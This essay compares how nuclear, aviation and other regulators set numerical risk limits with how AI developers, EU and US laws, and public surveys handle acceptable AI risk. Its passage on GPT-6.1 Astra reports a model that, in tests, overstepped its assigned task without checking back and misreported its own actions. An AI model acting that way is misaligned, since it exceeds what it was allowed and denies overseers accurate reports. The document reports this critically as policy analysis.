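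According to Behrens and Özcan, numerical thresholds matter less in Britain than in the United States because the British nuclear regulator judges each plant's safety case individually. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") would also be hard to write into a formal specification. A verifier can check whether a design's risk stays below 1 in 10,000, but to check ALARP it would need a list of the other designs the operator could have built, with their prices, and whoever compiles that list can leave out the expensive ones.

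HSE chose the limits itself, partly by comparing them with risks that people already faced at work and on the roads. It invited public comments on the framework, which already contained the limits, and published a revised version in 1992.

### The American nuclear safety goals

US law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents but doesn't define the term. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, took seven years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to state numerical safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) is a history of that work.

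The NRC's expert advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a first set of goals in 1980. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. One of the three panels at the first workshop dealt with economic, ethical and sociopolitical questions. The NRC published a draft for public comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983, tested it for two years and adopted a final statement in August 1986.

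Under the final goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's existing risk of sudden accidental death. The plant's operation should also add no more than 0.1% to the surrounding population's risk of dying of cancer. These limits are about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year, respectively. Like Starr, the NRC used the risks people already live with as the measure, so the limit on sudden deaths gets looser if the country's roads become more dangerous.

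How much risk a limit allows depends heavily on what "average" and "near" mean. The 1982 draft set its limit on sudden death for "an individual or ... the population" near a plant, but the 1983 version changed this to "an average individual". For cancer, the draft counted everyone within 50 miles, and the final statement reduced this to 10. If a plant raises the cancer risk of only the 10,000 people closest to it, the added risk averaged over a region of a million people is a hundredth of the added risk to those 10,000.

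A similar choice had come up earlier over what counts as a serious accident. In 1973, staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested that serious accidents, which they defined as any with radiation doses above the limits used for choosing reactor sites, should happen less than once per million reactor-years. In 1976, the advisory committee proposed the same frequency limit for a far worse accident, one comparable to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

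The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade group, proposed a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. This was numerically looser than the NRC's goals, but it applied to the most exposed person, while the NRC averaged risk over everyone nearby, so the forum's limit could have been stricter for some neighbours. The forum's spending requirement was more clearly looser than the NRC's. It would have required spending up to $100 to avoid one man-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over a population, which the forum equated to $1 million per life saved. The NRC's figure was $1,000 per man-rem, or about $10 million per life on the same conversion.

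The final statement was not a regulation, and the NRC has since insisted that safety goals are ["goals" and not limits]. It had already said in 1982 that the numbers should aid professional judgment, not replace it. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty in the estimates, but it also means that the public gave its views on goals rather than on limits that operators must never exceed.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

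In US aircraft certification, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues take the figure from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document.

Engineers derived the number from the accident record and a convenient assumption. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The engineers reasoned that a new design should have no more than one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed, without a count from any real aircraft, that about 100 different failures could each bring an aircraft down. Dividing by 100 gave each failure a limit of one occurrence per billion flight-hours.

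A limit per flight-hour also doesn't cap the total number of accidents. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year and only just meets the target of one accident in 10 million hours, it will have about five accidents a year. If the flying hours double, the permitted number of accidents doubles too. The same would be true of an AI system with a limit per query. The risk is also spread unevenly. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year bears 40 times the risk of a passenger who flies 20, and people under the flight path bear some risk even if they never fly.

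FAA officials and aviation engineers set the one-in-a-billion figure with much less public debate than the NRC's goals received. The regulation only requires that such failures be "extremely improbable". The figure is in guidance for the engineers who have to show compliance, which few passengers would know to comment on. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have displaced the democratic setting of thresholds, and they describe the older American thresholds as largely the result of broad democratic deliberation. That description fits the NRC's workshops and comment rounds fairly well but fits the aviation figure less well, although the FAA does answer to elected politicians.

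### F-N curves and the choice of slope

Regulators who want to limit large accidents separately from small ones can use an F-N curve, the "societal risk curve" that Dalrymple and colleagues mention. It plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people, showing either how often they occur or how often they are allowed to occur. The idea developed from a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, whose limit was based on the amount of radioactive iodine released, not the number of deaths.

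Both axes of the graph usually have logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies by ten, and the limit is usually a straight line. If the limit allows accidents killing 10 or more people once in 1,000 years, the rest of the line follows from

`F(N) = 0.001 × (N/10)^(-a)`

where −a is the slope. For 1,000 deaths, N/10 is 100. With a slope of −1, the allowed frequency is 0.001/100, or once in 100,000 years. With a slope of −2, it is 0.001/100², or once in 10 million years. The table adds a slope of −1.2, for a reason given below.

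| Accidents that kill at least | Slope −1: once in | Slope −1.2: once in | Slope −2: once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 people | 10,000 years | about 16,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 1,000 people | 100,000 years | about 250,000 years | 10 million years |
| 10,000 people | 1 million years | about 4 million years | 1 billion years |

A slope of −1 gives no extra weight to larger accidents. It allows accidents that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people to cause as many deaths on average as those that kill 10 to 100, about one death every 43 years in each case. A slope of −2 allows the larger accidents to cause only a hundredth as many deaths as the smaller ones. Choosing a slope therefore means deciding how much worse it is for people to die together than separately, which accident data cannot determine.

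Different bodies have given large accidents different weights. General Atomics, a reactor company, drew a line with a slope of −1 for property damage in 1981 because it considered equal treatment of risks appropriate for commercial practice. The NRC's advisory committee wanted a slight aversion to large accidents and proposed a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths in 1980. Used as an exponent, this coefficient makes one accident with 1,000 deaths count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. It corresponds to the middle column of the table. The NRC's own goals contain no such weight. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants has used a slope of −2, while British practice has mostly kept to −1.

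How high to set the limit is also a choice. General Atomics offered two versions of its public health limit. For an accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one version allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1.

There is a respectable case for a slope of −1, because a steeper slope may lead to more deaths overall if it takes money away from preventing small accidents. Zeckhauser and Viscusi complained in *Risk within Reason* (1990) that society overreacts to unlikely but conspicuous risks and does too little about voluntary ones such as driving and diet. Linnerooth-Bayer takes up their question in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* and notes that most premature deaths do not happen in collective disasters. One argument for a steeper slope is that a disaster can destroy a town along with the hospital and the families that would have looked after the survivors,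 so its harm can exceed the sum of the deaths. Estimates for very large accidents are also the least reliable, which is a reason to leave a margin. The two sides disagree about what to count, so a calculation cannot settle the question.

Once somebody has chosen the line, it is easy to write as a set of formal rules. For the invented grid controller, two points on the line with a slope of −1 would be roughly:

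`P<=0.001 [ F<=8760 deaths>=10 ]`

`P<=0.00001 [ F<=8760 deaths>=1000 ]`

For a slope of −2, the engineer would add two zeros to the second threshold. A reader unfamiliar with F-N curves would have no reason to notice that this changed the attitude to disasters.

### Consent, averages and the missing accident record

Starr's method, the NRC's percentages and the aviation target all start from risks people were already running. But people may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Otway and Cohen point out that accident records show how large the risks were, but not how people perceived them when they made their decisions.

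Starr had found that accident rates in mining rose with pay. This looks like better evidence of consent, because a miner can in principle refuse the job. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for the work, and cited handbooks in which job hazards account for at most 10% of industrial wages. When they subtracted $2 an hour for basic services, Starr's cubic relationship between pay and accidents became roughly a straight line. Small coal mines also had more accidents than larger ones but generally paid less. It seems more likely that the men in the small mines had few other job offers than that they minded danger less.

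The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has long objected that totals and averages hide who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it, as with the 10,000 neighbours in the cancer example. Starr himself described a system of values in which a year of disability for one person is worse than one day for each of 365 people, although the total is the same. Regulators can partly account for who bears a risk when they set limits. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Such limits can correct an unfair distribution of risk, but they aren't evidence that anyone agreed to bear it.

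AI also lacks the accident record behind these numbers. Even in aviation, it would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the failure rate is no more than one in a billion flight-hours. That is 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock for more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate by combining the measured failure rates of separate systems. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Three copies of one AI model are not independent, since they will tend to make the same mistake on the same input. A newly trained version may also behave differently from the one whose failures were recorded.

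A numerical risk limit can be useful even without a track record. There was no method for estimating the risk of the most common type of reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Only four years later, the NRC's advisers thought numerical goals would be useful yardsticks where engineers had to rely on judgment. People can decide how much risk they will accept before anyone knows how to show that a system meets that limit. But calling a system safe because its estimated risk falls below the limit requires trust in the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable.

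The nuclear precedent is less helpful for deliberate harm. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. It said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low, but gave no number. An AI regulator that copied this approach would have no numerical threshold for the risk of someone using a model to plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

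## Who sets the acceptable level of risk for AI today?

The companies that develop the most capable AI models mostly decide how much risk is acceptable, under policies they wrote themselves. The main European and Californian laws set no maximum probability for any kind of disaster from these models, accidental or deliberate, whereas the NRC at least had numbers for accident risk.

Every release of an AI model involves a decision about how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody writes it down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with its help. They examined company policies in 2024 and found that many developers seemed to weigh harms against benefits, but none appeared to have a clear limit on how likely or severe a harm could be. Google had promised to go ahead only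 where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which Koessler and colleagues call a very vague risk threshold.

### Capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds

Most large developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's own policy requires further safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, its safeguards or an estimate of the risk.

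A model's capability is only one part of the risk it poses. Suppose a hypothetical model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and 10 people a year would try to use it that way. Suppose also that each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and that the model's help then raises the chance of a successful attack by 5 percentage points. The model would add 0.005 attacks a year (10 × 0.01 × 0.05), or one every 200 years. With a capability threshold, the company would know that the model needs safeguards. If it also had a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, it would know that these safeguards are too weak and that the chance of getting past them must fall 50-fold, to about 0.02%.

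Nobody knows those three inputs well, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but to derive them from a risk threshold. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could lead to harm, and finally identify the capabilities that would push the risk above that limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

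Unless the acceptable level of risk is set first, a company can choose the abilities and safeguards that suit its plans and then persuade itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list protection against this motivated reasoning as one benefit of risk thresholds. They also warn that a company that has to meet a threshold has a reason to produce low risk estimates. They recommend that companies experiment with risk thresholds, but they consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

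### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in February 2026, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

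In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. The amount of risk Anthropic accepts therefore depends partly on its least careful competitors.

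The industry-wide recommendations don't contain a risk threshold either. For biological weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. Developers might disagree about whether doubling a tiny risk is significant. Anthropic acknowledges that different actors may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

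Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff experts draft a Risk Report, in which they must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The Trust comes closest to representing the public, although the public doesn't choose its members.

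The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year as long as any of them is available. Each company can correctly argue that withdrawing its model would change almost nothing. If all five reason this way, the public bears a 1% yearly risk that nobody decided was acceptable.

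Anthropic's policy deals with this partly through disclosure. The company must admit when it considers the absolute risk significant, and if it relies on a marginal argument, it must also report what it has done to encourage regulation. Readers can then see the reasoning, but the 1% remains. GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of the new wording, but it also means the old wording protected the public less than it seemed to.

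### Thresholds in use in 2026

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company can also meet it if automation probably doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, the doubled rate is about 81-fold (9 × 9).

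METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of this risk using private company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. They also show that crossing a capability threshold reveals little about the size of the risk.

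According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, the public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Zinner also quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic states that it has now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

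Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and outside review of the Risk Reports. Keeping even users backed by powerful states from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe remains a recommendation. So Anthropic defined the threshold, chose what would follow from meeting it, and later decided that it had met the threshold.

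Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models and delayed that training by at least six weeks, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company that sets its own standard can evidently tighten it quickly, even when doing so delays its own models.

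OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. In its April 2025 version, "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have critical cyber capability and kept many training and testing jobs paused until those jobs met stricter security requirements. It then released GPT-6 Astra, having said before the launch that it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first.

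The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. In some tests it had gone beyond its assigned task without checking back, or had not accurately reported its actions. The High and Critical levels describe what a model is able to do, but Jain objected to how this one behaved, so OpenAI applied a standard beyond its capability thresholds. In these remarks, Jain does not say how often a model may overstep its authorisation and still pass.

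Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. A customer who wants a long job finished benefits from a persistent model, while the owner of a computer system that the model enters without permission bears part of the risk, perhaps without ever having used the model. OpenAI made the trade-off for both of them. It chose caution and gave up a planned launch, which is evidence that self-governance can restrain a company. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard, or whether OpenAI would keep that standard if a competitor released a similar model first.

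### What the European Union delegates

Legislators could take this decision away from companies. In the AI Act of 2024, the European Union mostly delegated it.

The invented grid controller would fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover safety components in electricity supply. Koessler and colleagues quote Article 9(5), which requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges or give a number. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, judges first because it is responsible for the system's risk management. For systems of this kind, the provider also checks that the product meets the law, without an outside certifier. A public authority can dispute the result later.

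Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write the standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee's membership in *Bias Baked In* (2025). Of the 143 members it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

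That count doesn't show how anyone argued or voted, and national standards bodies have to approve the final text. Company engineers also know things about AI systems that a committee needs. But people whose employers will have to meet a risk limit have an interest in how strict it is, and voters can't remove them. Civil-society groups may take part, though few have the staff for years of technical meetings.

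The most important standard here is prEN 18228, on risk management. It was still a draft in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure because the AI standards were late. Even the finished standard may not set an acceptable level of risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. If the drafters follow that model, the decision will have passed from legislators to the Commission, then to a committee, and then back to the company. The grid company would still have to choose its own acceptable level of risk, such as 1 in 10,000.

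Letting companies set their own risk limits makes some sense, because one number would hardly suit both a grid controller and software that ranks job applicants, and the maker of a device may know best which failures are likely. A standard can require a company to write down its limit before it sees the test results, which makes the limit harder to change afterwards. But this doesn't make the limit more acceptable to the people exposed to the risk, such as patients on ventilators.

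The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

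A public process selected which harms count, but each company chooses how much of each harm to tolerate. For each risk, the company defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. The company may also include estimates of risk. It then explains how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

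This resembles what the companies were already doing, and GovAI notes that their frameworks served as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules. But the Commission can demand information, fine a developer or require it to withdraw a model, so a developer that sets an unreasonably high risk limit may have to defend it to a public body, which doesn't happen under a purely voluntary policy. When the Commission objects to a limit, however, it has no published number of its own to compare that limit with.

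### American laws, auditors and the White House accord

Under California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework, which makes the developer's risk tolerance partly binding. But the developer still chooses that tolerance, and it can revise the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

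The law's definition of a catastrophe includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But the risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and the law sets no probability threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, would have banned the release of models that create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court would have had to decide, perhaps after an accident, how much risk was unreasonable.

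These laws and policies contain plenty of numbers, but the ones below measure something other than the probability of harm.

| Text | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | computing power used in training |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | size of the harm |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | size of the harm |
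| Anthropic's 2026 policy | double the normal pace of progress | effect of AI on research |

In the rule `P<=ε [ F<=T H ]`, the severity figures help define `H`, but the probability limit, ε, has no value. An engineer would have to choose one to turn SB 53 into a complete formal specification.

Some proposals would have private auditors decide how much risk is acceptable. Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits. Each organisation would submit a plan, and the attorney general would decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The text set no numerical limit. If several organisations held licences, developers could choose among them, and the one that accepted the most risk might attract the most business. The attorney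 general could revoke its licence, but would need some standard for deciding that it had accepted too much.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures is a risk limit, and the accord is voluntary. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also encourages steps similar to the work Anthropic has begun with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access.

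An auditor needs a standard to check a company against. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, which explicitly doesn't judge the substance of the outcomes. Like verification, this review can show that the company did what it said it would do, but the company may have promised too little. Anthropic's external reviews of Risk Reports go further, since the reviewers may dispute the company's reasoning and its assessment of the risk, but they can't block a release.

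Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would change this. As Mathur describes it, government agencies or licensed third parties would have to test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but somebody would have to decide what "very small" means for a regulator with the power to block a model.

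A bill's details can also undo much of its purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism of an earlier draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. He also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its main policy. In reply, Amodei listed decisions that had required some sacrifice from the company, including its support for SB 53.

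Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under their bill, elected politicians would themselves set the risk tolerance for these systems at zero. Somebody would still have to decide which systems the ban covers, and that decision needs evidence about how likely humans are to lose control of them.

### Have developers replaced democratic thresholds?

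Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the present arrangement transfers power from democratic institutions to AI companies and AI safety organisations. They say these groups justify looser limits by citing a race with China and speculative threats to human survival. They add that the companies borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" without accepting the limits engineers have to meet.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on the nuclear engineer Starr to oppose the argument that an AI race justifies taking more risk. Starr thought that autocratic and military organisations judged risks mainly by the total loss to society, while democracies also considered how heavily a loss fell on each person. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a government that accepts more danger to individuals to stay ahead of an autocracy has adopted the autocracy's way of judging risk. Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral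 promise is similar to the race argument, although it applies to any careless competitor. In both cases, a rival's conduct raises the risk that people at home have to bear.

But their account of the past is too favourable. They note that even Starr, who wanted technologists only to measure risks, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. As with the aviation and British limits, experts have often proposed the limit, and the public has had a say later or not at all.

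It is not unusual for a young technology to lack public limits on risk. Behrens and Özcan found that several hazardous industries got theirs surprisingly late, often after an accident. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. In the four mature industries Behrens and Özcan examined (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it, so a reactor operator, for example, can't relax its limit to match a competitor's.

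Experts often set the older risk limits, but a public body adopted them and could enforce them against a company that disagreed. In AI, the chief executive who benefits from a release often also approves the judgement that it is safe enough. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei, who called for a slower commercial race while his company was leading it and preparing to sell shares. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because the next chief executive may not be.

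Whether developers have "replaced" democratic thresholds also depends on how the AI is used. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, already defines acceptable risk. If the military uses a general AI model in a weapon system without holding it to that standard, it replaces an existing limit with a looser one. This kind of case concerns Khlaaf and Myers West most. No legislature had set a limit for a chatbot's contribution to biological terrorism, so developers set their own. Developers have also asked for outside control. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether each relevant developer's safety arguments are adequate.

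Knowing how large a risk is doesn't give a company the authority to accept it on other people's behalf. Defenders of the developers often argue that regulators don't know enough, and METR's review supports this up to a point. METR needed extensive private data to reach its view, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, so a regulator working from public documents would have known less. It might also set a limit that no safeguard could meet, or choose a test that measures the wrong ability. These are reasons to give regulators access and expert staff.

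The uncertainty of the estimates is a stronger argument against a numerical limit. If one expert puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, a limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't help a regulator who can't tell which is right. But even without a numerical limit, a public body could choose the capability thresholds, specify the safeguards each one requires, and rule on whether a developer's "strong argument" is strong enough. Developers now make most of these choices too, so the difficulty of estimating probabilities can't fully explain why they are in charge.

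Speed is another reason to leave the details to companies or committees. Anthropic (2026) lists three revisions of its policy within about three months of the February rewrite, and a fourth followed in July. One corrected an ambiguity that readers had noticed in the definition of doubled AI progress, and another revised the threshold for novel biological weapons. A parliament could hardly have made changes this quickly, and a specialised agency might not have either, since the NRC took seven years to produce its safety goals.

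A company can loosen its safety policy as quickly as it can correct it. Anthropic's board can approve a change in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish it the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. A legislature could let companies tighten their limits immediately but require a regulator's consent before they relax them, since relaxing them exposes the public to more risk. Developers would keep most of the speed they need to respond to new dangers.

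## Do the public, experts and developers accept the same risks?

AI companies set most of the limits on AI risk, and the people exposed to that risk might have chosen different ones. Some researchers have asked the public how much risk they would accept. Most respondents want far less risk than experts expect AI to cause, but their answers depend heavily on what benefits they are told they would get in return.

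### The Queensland survey

In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians for their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

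Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, although many of them would not live to see the benefits. Half of all respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives.

These answers are hard to turn into one risk threshold. Suppose AI must kill no more people on average than flying does, and a catastrophe means the death of 10% of humanity, or about 810 million people. Noetel puts deaths from flying at about 150 a year, which comes to 11,250 between now and 2100. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 could then be at most 0.0014% (11,250 divided by 810 million). A 1% chance is about 700 times higher. If 94% wanted aviation-level safety and only half refused the 1% risk, at least 44% of the sample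 wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse the 1% risk.

Some of those people presumably hadn't worked out what aviation-level safety would mean. But the second question also involves enormous benefits, and a person can consistently demand airline safety from an ordinary product while accepting more danger for 20 extra years of life. On the delay question, somebody can prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk without agreeing that 0.5% is acceptable.

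### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel writes that, according to expert forecasts, AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so this implies at least 600,000 deaths a year from AI. He also compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which gives about the same total if each carries 330 people. AI has not killed anywhere near that many people, so the figure must be an average death toll across possible futures, weighted by their probability.

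The article doesn't show the calculation, but its forecasts of 2% to 12% by 2100 match the results of a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Assuming a population of 8.1 billion and 75 years until 2100, the calculation would be as follows.

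| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a smaller catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 45 million | 316 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of deaths from flying | 4,000 | 28,000 |

The last row matches Noetel's first figure and comes close to the 30,000 he gives for AI experts, so he probably calculated both figures this way. The calculation assumes that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of people, that the population stays the same, and that the median forecast is the true probability. It also spreads the deaths evenly over 75 years. It leaves out smaller AI accidents and any lives that AI saves.

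About two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. If every catastrophe killed only 10% of people, the multiple would fall from 4,000 to about 1,500. The image of daily plane crashes is misleading because the same forecasts imply a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens this century.

The multiple also depends on the unit of exposure. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *How Flying Measures Up Against Everyday Risks* (2026) describes ways of stating the danger of flying per mile, trip, hour, year or lifetime, and recommends the risk per trip for a traveller worried about one journey. Among 8.1 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of 1 in 13,500 per person. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, so someone who flies ten times a year would face about 220 times as much risk from AI as from flying.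 If each chatbot query could instead carry the same risk as one flight, a billion queries a day would allow about 12,000 deaths a year.

The comparison's biggest weakness is that it sets recorded deaths against forecasts. Airlines have carried billions of passengers, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases. Still, AI's expected death toll would be higher than that of flying unless the forecasts were thousands of times too high. Noetel's conclusion that experts expect more risk than the public says it will tolerate doesn't depend on the exact multiple.

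### Risk expected and risk accepted

Noetel's comparison doesn't show that experts tolerate more risk than the public does. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask both groups how much risk they would accept, but most surveys of experts measure only how much risk they expect.

In October 2023, Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so some must have given very high figures. Before the public event, held at Harvard, the audience answered a similar question with a mean of 50.5%, though people who attend such an event are presumably more worried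 than most. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the possibility that the researchers' survey was also biased towards alarm.

Experts also disagree among themselves. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. The paper explains this as a gap in knowledge, but people who were already worried may also be more likely to read about safety.

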